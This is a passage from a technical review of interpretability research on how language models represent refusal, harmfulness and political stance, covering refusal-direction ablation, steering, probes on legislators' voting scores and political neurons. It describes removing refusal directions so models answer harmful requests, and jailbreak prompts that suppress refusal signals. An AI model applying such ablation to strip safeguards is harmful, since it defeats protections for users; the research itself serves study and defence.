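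The directions might still be different handles on the same mechanism. Being perpendicular doesn't rule this out, because later layers compute new activations from the edited ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference of means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ satisfy it if, at every layer $\ell$ considered,

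$$\cos(h_\ell, u) = \cos(h_\ell^{\setminus v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(h_\ell^{\setminus u}, v),$$

where $h_\ell^{\setminus v}$ is the activation when $v$ has been ablated throughout the model. In words, deleting one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged all the way through.

The search found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together had a larger effect than ablating fewer of them, which suggests that they contribute separately. The team acknowledges that the mechanisms may be less distinct than they look, because it optimised every direction towards the same target responses. The condition also applies to political directions, since ablating a left-right direction that is perpendicular to a direction for political knowledge could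 still damage that knowledge several layers later.

### Many kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are missing information, tasks they have no way to do, and questions that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three instruct models. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for incomplete or impossible requests.

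The exact cosines may be inaccurate because each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, and small samples can distort a measured cosine. Ten of the 11 directions also used the same pool of ordinary prompts as their baseline, which would make them somewhat similar in any case.

Steering with these different directions had very similar effects. On 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal, all 11 directions raised Gemma's refusal rate to at least 92% on both halves. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model, except with the direction for incomplete requests. In Qwen, that direction left refusal rates near their starting value of 50%. Differences between directions can be hard to see when rates are close to 100%, but the trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was also similar when steering was weaker.

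The wording of the refusals depended on the steering direction. The direction for humanising questions made the model stress that it isn't human, the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and safety directions made it mention illegality and harm.

Ablation separated the directions more clearly. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30–50% of the incomplete, impossible and humanising requests. On a pooled test set, removing it turned only 2–14% of refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall on safety prompts. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 70–87% of refusals into answers, so the kinds seem to have something in common.

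### A shared core

A shared core with category-specific additions would explain both results. Suppose that the direction for refusal of kind $i$ is

$$r_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; s_i,$$

where $c$ is the core, $s_i$ is specific to that kind, and all of these unit vectors are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two refusal directions is then $\rho$. If $\rho = 0.5$, steering by $\alpha$ along any of them adds about $0.71\alpha$ to the core, so each one pushes the model equally hard towards refusing. The specific part can change the wording.

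Now suppose the experimenter ablates $r_i$ while the model handles a request of another kind, $j$, with activation $h = a c + b s_j$. The component along $r_i$ is $\sqrt{\rho}\, a$, and subtracting it leaves a core reading of

$$a - \sqrt{\rho}\, a \cdot \sqrt{\rho} = (1 - \rho)\, a.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, half of the core signal and all of $b s_j$ remain, which could easily be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging over many kinds mostly cancels the specific parts, so a pooled direction lies closer to $c$, and ablating it removes more of the core signal.

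Joad and colleagues looked for this structure with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small group of features recurred across the 11 kinds, and a larger group appeared in only one or two. Refusal directions rebuilt from the top-ranked features had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. Steering with ten of these features reproduced the general push towards refusal, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

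The autoencoder evidence covers only Gemma and Llama, and only the token just before the reply, so it can't show how the model reached that state. But if political stances had the same structure as refusal, adding a direction found from texts about guns could shift a model's answers on abortion, while removing it could leave most of the model's abortion stance intact. An experimenter who only added the direction would then overestimate how unified the model's ideology was.

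### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later partly answered the question of what the refusal direction means. The study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. It looked especially at cases where the model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last instruction token, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last prompt token they resembled those for other requests that the model was about to answer.

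This pattern suggests that the model detects harm first and selects refusal a few tokens later. To test this distinction causally, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

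The steering test is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that sounds like refusing. A reader of the team's online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked whether a direction that produces "No" really mediates refusal. One of the researchers replied that its effect may be "more shallow", directly eliciting refusal words. The test still distinguishes harmfulness from refusal, but it may capture refusal words more than a general decision to decline.

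The separation also holds when refusal fails. Some prompts written to get around safety training suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Further training that made models accept harmful requests left their representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. In Qwen2, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built on that representation caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and it introduces a method that trains models to couple them.

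A model can therefore stop refusing while still representing a request as harmful. The routing hypothesis predicts the same pattern for political stances.

### Moral judgement after refusal is ablated

If refusal drew on a model's moral judgement, removing refusal should damage that judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this by giving three instruct models 48 forced-choice moral scenarios before and after ablating a single refusal direction.

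| Model | Harmful requests refused | Correct moral judgements out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 42 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 36 → 29 |

The changes in OLMo and Qwen were within the range that random directions produced. Llama's loss was far outside that range and began before refusal changed at all. At half strength, the model got four fewer scenarios right while still refusing 90% of harmful requests. Llama had therefore lost some of its ability to judge the scenarios, even though probes still distinguished moral from neutral text perfectly in all three models.

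Reblitz-Richardson traced the difference to what refusal depends on in each model. The experiment used pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied part of one request's activation into the other. The copied part lay in a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. In OLMo, copying it reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did about as well for refusal, at 33%. In Llama, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Llama's refusal appears to be entangled with its moral judgement, while OLMo's appears to depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm. The OLMo contrast is based on 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap includes zero, so it needs a larger replication.

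### Other dispositions after refusal is removed

Nobody appears to have published a test of left-right opinions before and after refusal ablation. The nearest evidence is about Taiwan. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compares two models with publicly released versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, scored answers on sovereignty from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. The altered Qwen model no longer refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its sovereignty scores moved 0.21 to 0.34 towards Taipei. But when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, it still gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.77. In NVIDIA's Bolt, which had hardly refused anything before the change, the scores moved by no more than 0.06. Refusal and stance are evidently distinct in both models, though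 they weren't fully independent in Qwen.

Removing refusal can also change decisions that have nothing to do with harm. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had original and altered versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model predict whether 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall, in 21,600 decisions overall. The original models never refused the task, but the altered Gemma predicted rises 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, while Qwen's rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1.

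Fafuła ruled out a general failure to follow instructions as the cause, at least in Qwen, where compliance with the required format was identical. But both altered models came from the same publisher, and the study had no version with a random direction removed, so it can't show whether the optimism came from losing refusal in particular or from editing the weights at all. A similar change in answers to a political questionnaire could look like a change of stance when the model had only become more likely to agree. Ko saw something close to this in Bolt, which became more likely to answer yes to statements on both sides.

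### Why refusal may be an easy case

Refusal is close to a yes-or-no act. When a model begins its reply, it either opens with something like "I can't help with that" or it doesn't, and the opening largely determines what follows. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the start of the reply used only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, considerably fewer than activations within the text of a request. With so few dimensions in use, a single direction's strong influence over refusal is unsurprising.

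A political stance has to shape the content of an answer. Essays for and against the minimum wage can open with the same sentence, then differ in which studies they cite, which objections they answer and whether they call the policy a protection or a burden. Those choices draw on what the model has learned about wages and about the people who argue over them. Removing refusal lets a model write an answer it was already able to write. Removing a stance has no such obvious result, because the model still has to write something about the minimum wage, and any way of weighing the arguments may favour a side.

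Refusal also seems to develop relatively late in training. In OLMo, the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, while the moral directions formed during pretraining and kept a cosine of 0.757 with their original orientation after post-training. Political knowledge presumably comes from pretraining too, so a political stance would have more existing representations to become entangled with. However, Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that base models already refuse some requests.

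Even refusal can't always be removed by ablating one direction. Ablation only halved Llama's refusals, and in GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusal while leaving the text coherent. If refusal can be this spread out, failing to remove a stance by ablating one direction is weak evidence that models represent stances differently from refusal.

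Some political behaviour also resembles refusal much more than an essay does. Tam's Llama called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before summarising both sides, and a stock opening like that could depend on just a few directions, though not necessarily the refusal directions. When Ko asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwanese independence, it replied in four of six cases only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. The version without the refusal direction did the same. Forced-choice questionnaires may also make stances look more like refusal, because they reduce a political position to a single word. A direction that controls the choice between "agree" and "disagree" might have much less influence over an essay on the same proposition.

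## Left and right as a direction in the model's activations

Most searches for a left-right direction start with politicians because members of the US Congress vote, speak and post in public, which lets researchers label their politics precisely, and because training data contains a great deal of text about them. But a direction learned from politicians may represent information about partisans, which a model needs whether or not its own answers favor a side.

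### Predicting how legislators vote

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied three chat models with about 7 billion weights each (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna). They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and every member of the 2019–2021 Congress). They wrote the start of each reply themselves, giving the year and the politician's name, and recorded the output of every attention head before the model continued.

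The probes' target was each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes without judging what the bills were about. The method places every legislator at a point in a policy space and adjusts the points until they reproduce the voting record as well as possible. Legislators who usually vote together end up close together. The first dimension runs from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative.

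Kim and colleagues trained a separate ridge probe on each head (Llama 2 has 1,024) using half the politicians, and tested it on the other half. They scored each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts everyone in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The best heads reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Nonlinear probes did about as well, at 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15.

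Party membership alone could produce much of that 0.85. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and every Democrat votes to the left of every Republican. Put the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. The party averages are then 1/4 and 3/4, which makes the variance between parties 1/16, while the variance of all the ranks together is 1/12. A probe that knows each politician's party, and orders the members of each party at random, has a rank correlation of

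$$\frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75.$$

The best heads score higher than this, so they carry some information about who is moderate and who is extreme, but most of their score could be achieved by knowing party alone.

Kim and colleagues worried that the models had memorised the voting scores, which are probably in the training data. They therefore tried the same probes, without retraining, on 400 news outlets that the company Ad Fontes Media had rated from left to right using politically balanced panels. When the models began a statement from each outlet, the probes' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72 to 0.80, which memorised voting scores couldn't explain.

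The team also ran a probe over essays as Mistral wrote them. In an essay on immigration, the reading was liberal while Mistral was writing supporters' arguments and conservative while it was writing opponents' arguments. The model's own position presumably didn't change between the two paragraphs, so the reading seems to follow whose argument the model is writing.

### What a name gives away

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and added two comparisons. In the first, the model reversed the letters of each politician's name, a task with no political content. The second used 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries, whose left-right scores come from a similar analysis of their votes. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each case.

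| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a member of Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Reversing the letters of the same names | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The letter-reversal scores are close to 0.75, the score that party alone would give. Reading a senator's name is apparently enough to make the senator's side available in the activations, even when the task doesn't require it. Nourji therefore warns against treating the probes as measures of ideology independent of the people named.

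The age of the European data doesn't explain the lower scores, because scores for Congresses from the same years were 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji suggests that European legislators appear less often in English text, and that their left-right divide may not match the American one. Either explanation is consistent with the probe measuring what the model learned about people from its training text. If the probe measured the model's own politics, it's hard to see why it would work less well for obscure politicians.

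Largely the same heads best predicted American and European scores, with correlations between the two rankings of 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from the letter-reversal task correlated less well with the political ones, at 0.48 to 0.62. This suggests that the model represents American and European politics partly in the same way, but Nourji trained separate probes for the two parliaments, so the same heads could represent them in different directions. The nearly identical wording of the two parliamentary prompts could also explain some of the similarity. Using the same wording to predict something non-political, such as year of birth, would show whether these heads encode facts about named people in general.

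### Adding the direction

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added the probes' directions to between 16 and 96 heads at every token while the models completed prompts of the form "Regarding [issue], I believe that". The models produced 1,134 statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each on a seven-point scale, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of ten Democratic, Republican and independent raters. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and had the least effect on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, such as the 2023 car workers' strike.

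Gurgurov and colleagues shifted answers to the Political Compass Test in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish by steering attention heads with a difference of means. They chose this method because it had steered better than a probe's weights in earlier work. Their results show that the effect is not limited to English or to American issues, at least in forced-choice answers.

Both studies show that steering along these directions is enough to produce partisan answers, but not that the models' unsteered answers depend on the directions. Steering may only activate whatever mechanism lets a model write for either party.

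Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of direction in tasks that don't require the model to write a speech. In the first task, the model judged whether each of 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it called most of the statements conservative, and when steered to the right, it called most of them liberal. A person who moves left also finds more of the world conservative, so this result is the best evidence from these steering studies that the direction can act as a stance.

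Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. Zhang tested five settings that differed in how many heads were steered, and in four of them a push to the left made the model call more statements liberal. Perhaps the steering made the idea "liberal" more active, which made the model more likely to use the word. The correlations behind these results are often above 0.9, but each is calculated from only seven averages, so they are evidence of a consistent trend but not of a large effect.

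Zhang then asked the models whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative. All three models overwhelmingly predicted that the liberal would vote for Biden, however they were steered. For the conservative, steering right made Llama 2 choose Biden more often and Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often, and it hardly affected Qwen. Zhang infers that judging texts and predicting votes use partly separate structures, and that post-training may also make election answers harder to steer. Steering may also have had little consistent effect because the prompt states the voter's ideology, so the model can answer from knowledge of how such people vote.

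### A direction from tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, objects that voting scores contain no information about how partisans talk, and instead uses 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly identified the author's party from a single tweet 64.4% of the time. Many of the tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", have no political content.

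Tam trained a logistic probe on the residual stream at each layer and scored each one by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen Democratic one (0.5 is chance). The probes were near chance in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and improved only slightly after that. Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the direction was stable by then and 14 layers remained through which a change could affect the output. The probe's AUC at layer 18 was 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation. The difference of means at the same layer scored only 0.715.

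The paper doesn't state whether the cross-validation kept each member's tweets in the same fold. If it didn't, the probe could have gained some accuracy by learning individual members' habits.

To see what the direction contained, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, at most 64 of them active at once. Five of the ten features with the most weight corresponded to recognisable party themes. One responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its 30 strongest examples were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its 30 strongest examples were all Democratic. A third responded to heated language from either party. At least part of the direction therefore consists of talking points from those years.

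Tam then gave the model 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects and either ablated the direction at layer 18 or amplified it by 15–30% of the activation's length. The paper includes the results for five of the sentences.

| Opening | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patient care | give everyone fairer, more effective cover | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
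| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but raise costs and risk jobs | raise earnings for 41 million workers | cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a public health crisis | be "reckless" | raise costs for people with existing conditions |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy | a "grave threat" to democracy | a power grab by Trump |
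| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the Democrats' progressive wing | the radical left |

Amplification reversed the stance on Medicare and the minimum wage, but not on Obamacare, where both versions opposed repeal and differed only in whom they cited. On the Supreme Court, pushing the model to the left made it oppose a plan that came from the left.

Many of the amplified answers included invented quotations. One attributed the phrase "grave threat" to Barack Obama at a Democratic fundraiser, and the answer about a taxpayers' nightmare attributed a quotation and a percentage to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. The people are real and mostly on the expected political side, but Tam could not trace the statements to any of them. The direction evidently gives access to the model's knowledge of who speaks for which party. Even when asked about the meaning of the American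 Dream, the model mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when pushed left and a conservative radio programme when pushed right. Answers about cars and home energy did not divide this way.

### What ablation left behind

With the direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally and the minimum wage in a balanced way. Its answer on Medicare for All was still conservative, and its answer on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam counts the Supreme Court answer as left-leaning, although the text in the paper opposes expanding the court. That answer also has an invented newspaper byline, so the model could fabricate sources even when the direction wasn't amplified.

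These results are hard to interpret because Tam does not show what the model wrote without the intervention. It might well have continued "Bernie Sanders represents" with "Vermont" then too. Tam also gives examples of each kind of change but does not say how many of the 150 prompts showed it, or compare the direction with a random one.

Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean, and they could all be true. The first is that the model leans left because of its training text or its human raters, and that this lean is spread through the weights, so no single deletion can remove it. This could explain the Obamacare answer but not the conservative one on Medicare. The second is that partisanship occupies several dimensions and the ablation removed only one. Removing several directions at once would test this. The third is that later layers rebuilt the signal from redundant copies, which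 removing the direction at every layer from 18 onwards would test.

Tam set the reading to zero, which could itself have pushed the answers towards one party. Alternatively, the wording of the openings may matter more than any political lean in the model. People who write "Packing the Supreme Court would be" are mostly against packing it, and people who write "Repealing Obamacare would" are mostly against repeal. A model that continued each sentence the way people usually do would produce this mixture of left and right without holding a stance.

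### Does the AUC gap show several dimensions?

Tam treats the gap between the probe (0.945) and the difference of means (0.715) as a sign that partisanship is multidimensional, but correlated noise can produce the same gap even when there is only one political signal.

Take a model with two numbers per activation,

$$x = p + e + n, \qquad y = n.$$

Here $p$ is the political signal, $+1.13$ for Republican tweets and $-1.13$ for Democratic ones. The other two terms are noise unrelated to party, with standard deviations of 1 for $e$ and 2.63 for $n$. The larger one, $n$, might be how formal the tweet is. The party averages differ only in $x$, so the difference of means points along $x$, where $n$ largely drowns out the signal. A trained probe learns to compute $x - y = p + e$, which cancels $n$. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUC is $\Phi\big(\text{gap}/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\big)$, where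 $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the distance between the party averages, and $\sigma$ is the spread within each party. The two directions give

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.26}{\sqrt{2}\times 2.81}\right) = 0.715 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.26}{\sqrt{2}\times 1}\right) = 0.945.$$

These are Tam's figures, from a model with one political signal. In general, the best linear probe for two classes with the same pattern of noise is

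$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the party averages and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together within each party. The probe and the difference of means part ways whenever $\Sigma$ is lopsided enough, however many political signals there are.

The example also shows a problem with ablating the probe's direction, as Tam did. Removing the component along $(1, -1)$ leaves the sum $x + y = p + e + 2n$, which still separates the parties with an AUC of about 0.62. Removing $x$, the worse direction for reading party, leaves only $n$, which contains no party information. So some partisan signal could have survived Tam's ablation even if the model represented party along only one dimension. Training a new probe after the ablation therefore wouldn't settle the number of dimensions, because the probe could succeed whether there was one or several.

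A better test would sort the tweets by topic, such as health care, guns and taxes, and compute the difference between the party averages for each topic. If there is one partisan signal, these differences should vary in length but, with large samples, point in nearly the same direction. If there are several, the directions for different topics should differ more than the directions computed from two random halves of one topic's tweets. Researchers could then ablate all the topic directions together and compare the model's answers with those after ablating an equal number of random directions, to test whether the extra dimensions explain the remaining lean.

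### One axis or several

Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left-right axis mixes up separate concepts. This would be another reason to expect several dimensions. They give the example of France's National Front, which people commonly describe as far right but which has supported left-leaning economic policies. They replaced the single axis with four: equality against markets, internationalism against the nation, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They built about 10,000 opposing statements on 17 topics and learned a vector for each axis in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

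In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the vectors for economic equality and for state authority had a correlation of 0.85, although the first belongs to the left and the second to the right. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the vectors conflate the concepts in early layers and separate them in later ones.

The early figure may have little to do with politics. The method behind it picks the direction in which the activations vary most. In early layers, left and right statements still overlap almost completely, so that direction could reflect any feature the statements share. The separation in later layers is more convincing, as is a test on new material. A probe trained on one left-right axis did well on held-out statements of the same kind but worse on questions from two public political quizzes, while the four separate probes stayed accurate.

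Hu and colleagues found a gap much smaller than Tam's AUC gap. In Llama 3 8B, their trained probes scored 0.96 on average and their differences of means scored 0.92. Their statements came in pairs on the same topic, so they had much less unrelated variation than a collection of tweets. The noise explanation predicts a smaller gap in this case, although the two studies used different data and different measures.

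Kim and colleagues defend the single axis by arguing that American politics has sorted along one line, so that a person's view on taxes predicts their view on abortion. They expect a single axis to work less well in less polarised countries. Their argument is compatible with the finding of Hu and colleagues. A model can hold separate concepts of equality and liberty, and one axis can still predict legislators' votes because American politicians combine the concepts in only a few ways. In an ablation study, deleting the shared axis could therefore leave most of each separate concept in place.

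*Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) offers a little more support for several axes. The study steered with separate social and economic vectors, each combined from five layers. The social vector reduced the bias score by 50%, while the economic one reduced it by less than 5%. But the score was based on counting words such as "equality" and "traditional", so a text that attacked equality would count as progressive.

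### The axis and the model's own side

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the axis represents a stance. It used the same Llama model as Tam, built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis from pairs of opposite words, and measured where 9,493 common English words fell on each. With no system prompt, positions on the two axes had almost no correlation (0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end (a correlation of 0.75). When it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer the conservative end tended to be nearer the good end (0.79).

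This separates knowledge from stance more clearly. The model has a left-right axis under every prompt, but when it adopts a side, that axis lines up differently with approval. These changes were very similar across eight models, and they resembled the differences between simpler language models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

Without a persona, Llama still tended to endorse liberal positions. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe on uncontroversial facts, and it gave the typical liberal claim on subjects such as climate change and elections an 86% probability of being true. So the model leaned left even though its left-right axis was neutral between good and bad. The lean seems tied to particular claims more than to the idea of being liberal. However, the team built the axis from single words and did not compare it with a direction learned from tweets or votes.

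The same study may help explain why steering gave Zhang inconsistent results. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis and measured how its ratings on another changed. The geometry of the persona in use predicted these side effects better than the geometry of the opposite persona, with correlations of 0.59 versus 0.44 for the liberal persona and 0.74 versus 0.57 for the conservative one. The effects of steering a model to the left can therefore depend on the persona it has already adopted.

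Other researchers start by treating political directions as knowledge of people's views. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reinterprets the directions as part of a learned mapping from a person's circumstances to their likely beliefs, and uses this mapping to reconstruct election results. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) reports that models' internal signals can reflect real people's preferences even when the models' answers distort them. Both uses require a model to represent views that may differ from those it expresses.

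An example from Hu and colleagues hints at what happens between this knowledge and the model's answer. They asked Mistral about taxing the rich to help the poor, steered it to the right, and decoded the most likely next word at each of the last eight layers. The top words became negative, as intended, but in the final two layers they gave way to "subject", which could begin a reply calling the question subjective. The routing hypothesis predicts this change, though this is only a single example.

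## Political neurons and features

A left-right direction describes the residual stream, which sums the outputs of the model's components, but it doesn't identify which components produce the left-right signal. Some researchers look for the source in individual feed-forward neurons, and others in sparse autoencoder features. If a stance is concentrated, a small set of neurons or features should account for it.

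### Finding neurons by training opposed copies

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for political neurons in two Llama and two Qwen models. Earlier work had found that training a model to lean right on one topic, such as race, also shifts its answers on others, such as the economy. The team suspected that this spillover comes from neurons shared by all political topics.

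Its training data had about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For example, one question is whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer is that it does, with arrest rates and sentencing as evidence, while the right-leaning answer is that people should avoid generalising and judge each case on its evidence.

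For each topic, the team trained one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. It then ran both copies over the same text and compared every neuron's activation at every token of the response. The score of neuron $i$ on topic $t$ is

$$S_i^t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(a_{i,j}^{\text{right}} - a_{i,j}^{\text{left}}\big)^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of response tokens. If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 0 in the left copy and 3, 2 and 1 in the right copy, the differences are 2, 0 and 1, and the score is $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$.

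The team kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores on each topic. If $N_t$ is the set for topic $t$, the general political neurons are those in all six sets, and the topic-specific neurons are whatever remains:

$$G = N_1 \cap N_2 \cap \dots \cap N_6, \qquad T_t = N_t \setminus G.$$

General neurons made up about 4.35% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and topic-specific neurons about 0.65%. The model has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of its 32 layers), so these shares are roughly 20,000 and 3,000 neurons. Zhang and colleagues found most of them in the topmost layers, although they wrote "middle and later layers" in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

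The two shares add up to 5% because 5% was the cut-off, so their total does not measure how much of the model deals with politics. The overlap among topics is more informative. Of the neurons selected for any one topic, 87% were also selected for all five others. If the six sets had been independent random picks, the expected overlap would have been $458{,}752 \times 0.05^6$, or less than a hundredth of one neuron.

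The overlap is real, but it may not be political. The score isn't adjusted for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. A neuron whose activations run into the tens will usually show a larger gap between two copies than one that stays below 0.1, whatever the copies learned. Some of the general neurons may therefore be those that change most with any further training. To check this, researchers could train one copy on formal answers to cookery questions and another on casual answers, then count how many of the 20,000 neurons are identified again.

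Squaring the differences also discards their sign, so a neuron that is more active in the right-leaning copy on crime but less active in that copy on the economy can score highly on both topics and count as general. Membership of $G$ therefore means that a neuron's activity changes on every topic, but not that it changes in the same direction. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, because a neuron selected for five of the six topics counts as topic-specific for all five.

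### Copying the neurons into the original model

To test whether these neurons control stance, the team first measured the original models' stances. Each model answered 100 questions per topic, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1). Llama 3.1 8B averaged −0.78 on both race and the economy (about 89% of answers labelled left-leaning) and −0.21 on science. The published prompt calls for an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective" without naming a side, and GPT-4o-mini had no neutral label, so the scores share the weakness of forced-choice tests.

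The team then used activation patching, recording the selected neurons' activations in a right-trained copy and inserting them into the original model while it wrote its answers. Patching the general neurons moved Llama's answers to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic moved answers on that topic considerably and answers on the others only a little. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in the other three models. They also used the Political Compass Test and a second online quiz to check that the effect carries over to other questions.

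The topic-specific result is more impressive, because a set of 3,000 neurons had an effect largely confined to one subject. It shows that a fine-tuned model stores at least part of what it learned about immigration, for example, separately from what it learned about crime.

Neither result shows what the original left lean depends on. The inserted activations came from a copy that had just been trained to lean right, so the experiment identified changes that are sufficient to produce the new stance. The old stance could depend on other neurons that training barely altered. Mean-ablating the general neurons in the original model would test this, but the 2025 paper describes no such experiment.

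The general set's effect is less surprising given its size and position. Its 20,000 neurons each add a vector to Llama's residual stream, which has only 4,096 entries, so together they could produce nearly any change in the stream. Many of them also sit close to the output, where activations increasingly reflect the next word the model will write. If the right-trained copy is about to write "illegal" where the original would write "undocumented", its late neurons already reflect much of that choice, and copying the set's activations may come close to copying the answer. For comparison, *DPN-LE* (2026), a method for controlling personality traits in models of similar size, intervenes on 0.5% of neurons.

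A random-neuron control would help here, but the 2025 paper describes one only for a later fine-tuning experiment, not for patching. Such a control was informative in an exploratory forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, where steering the 100 neurons ranked highest on a measure of influence changed the model's raw score for an answer by 11.06, while steering random neurons changed it by 0.05. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether the neurons their scores single out are causally important.

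A purely random set of neurons would be a weak baseline for the political neurons. The team chose the political neurons because their activations differed most between the copies, so patching random ones would almost inevitably change the model less. A fairer comparison would use the same number of neurons from the same layers and scale the changes to the same size.

### Freezing the general neurons

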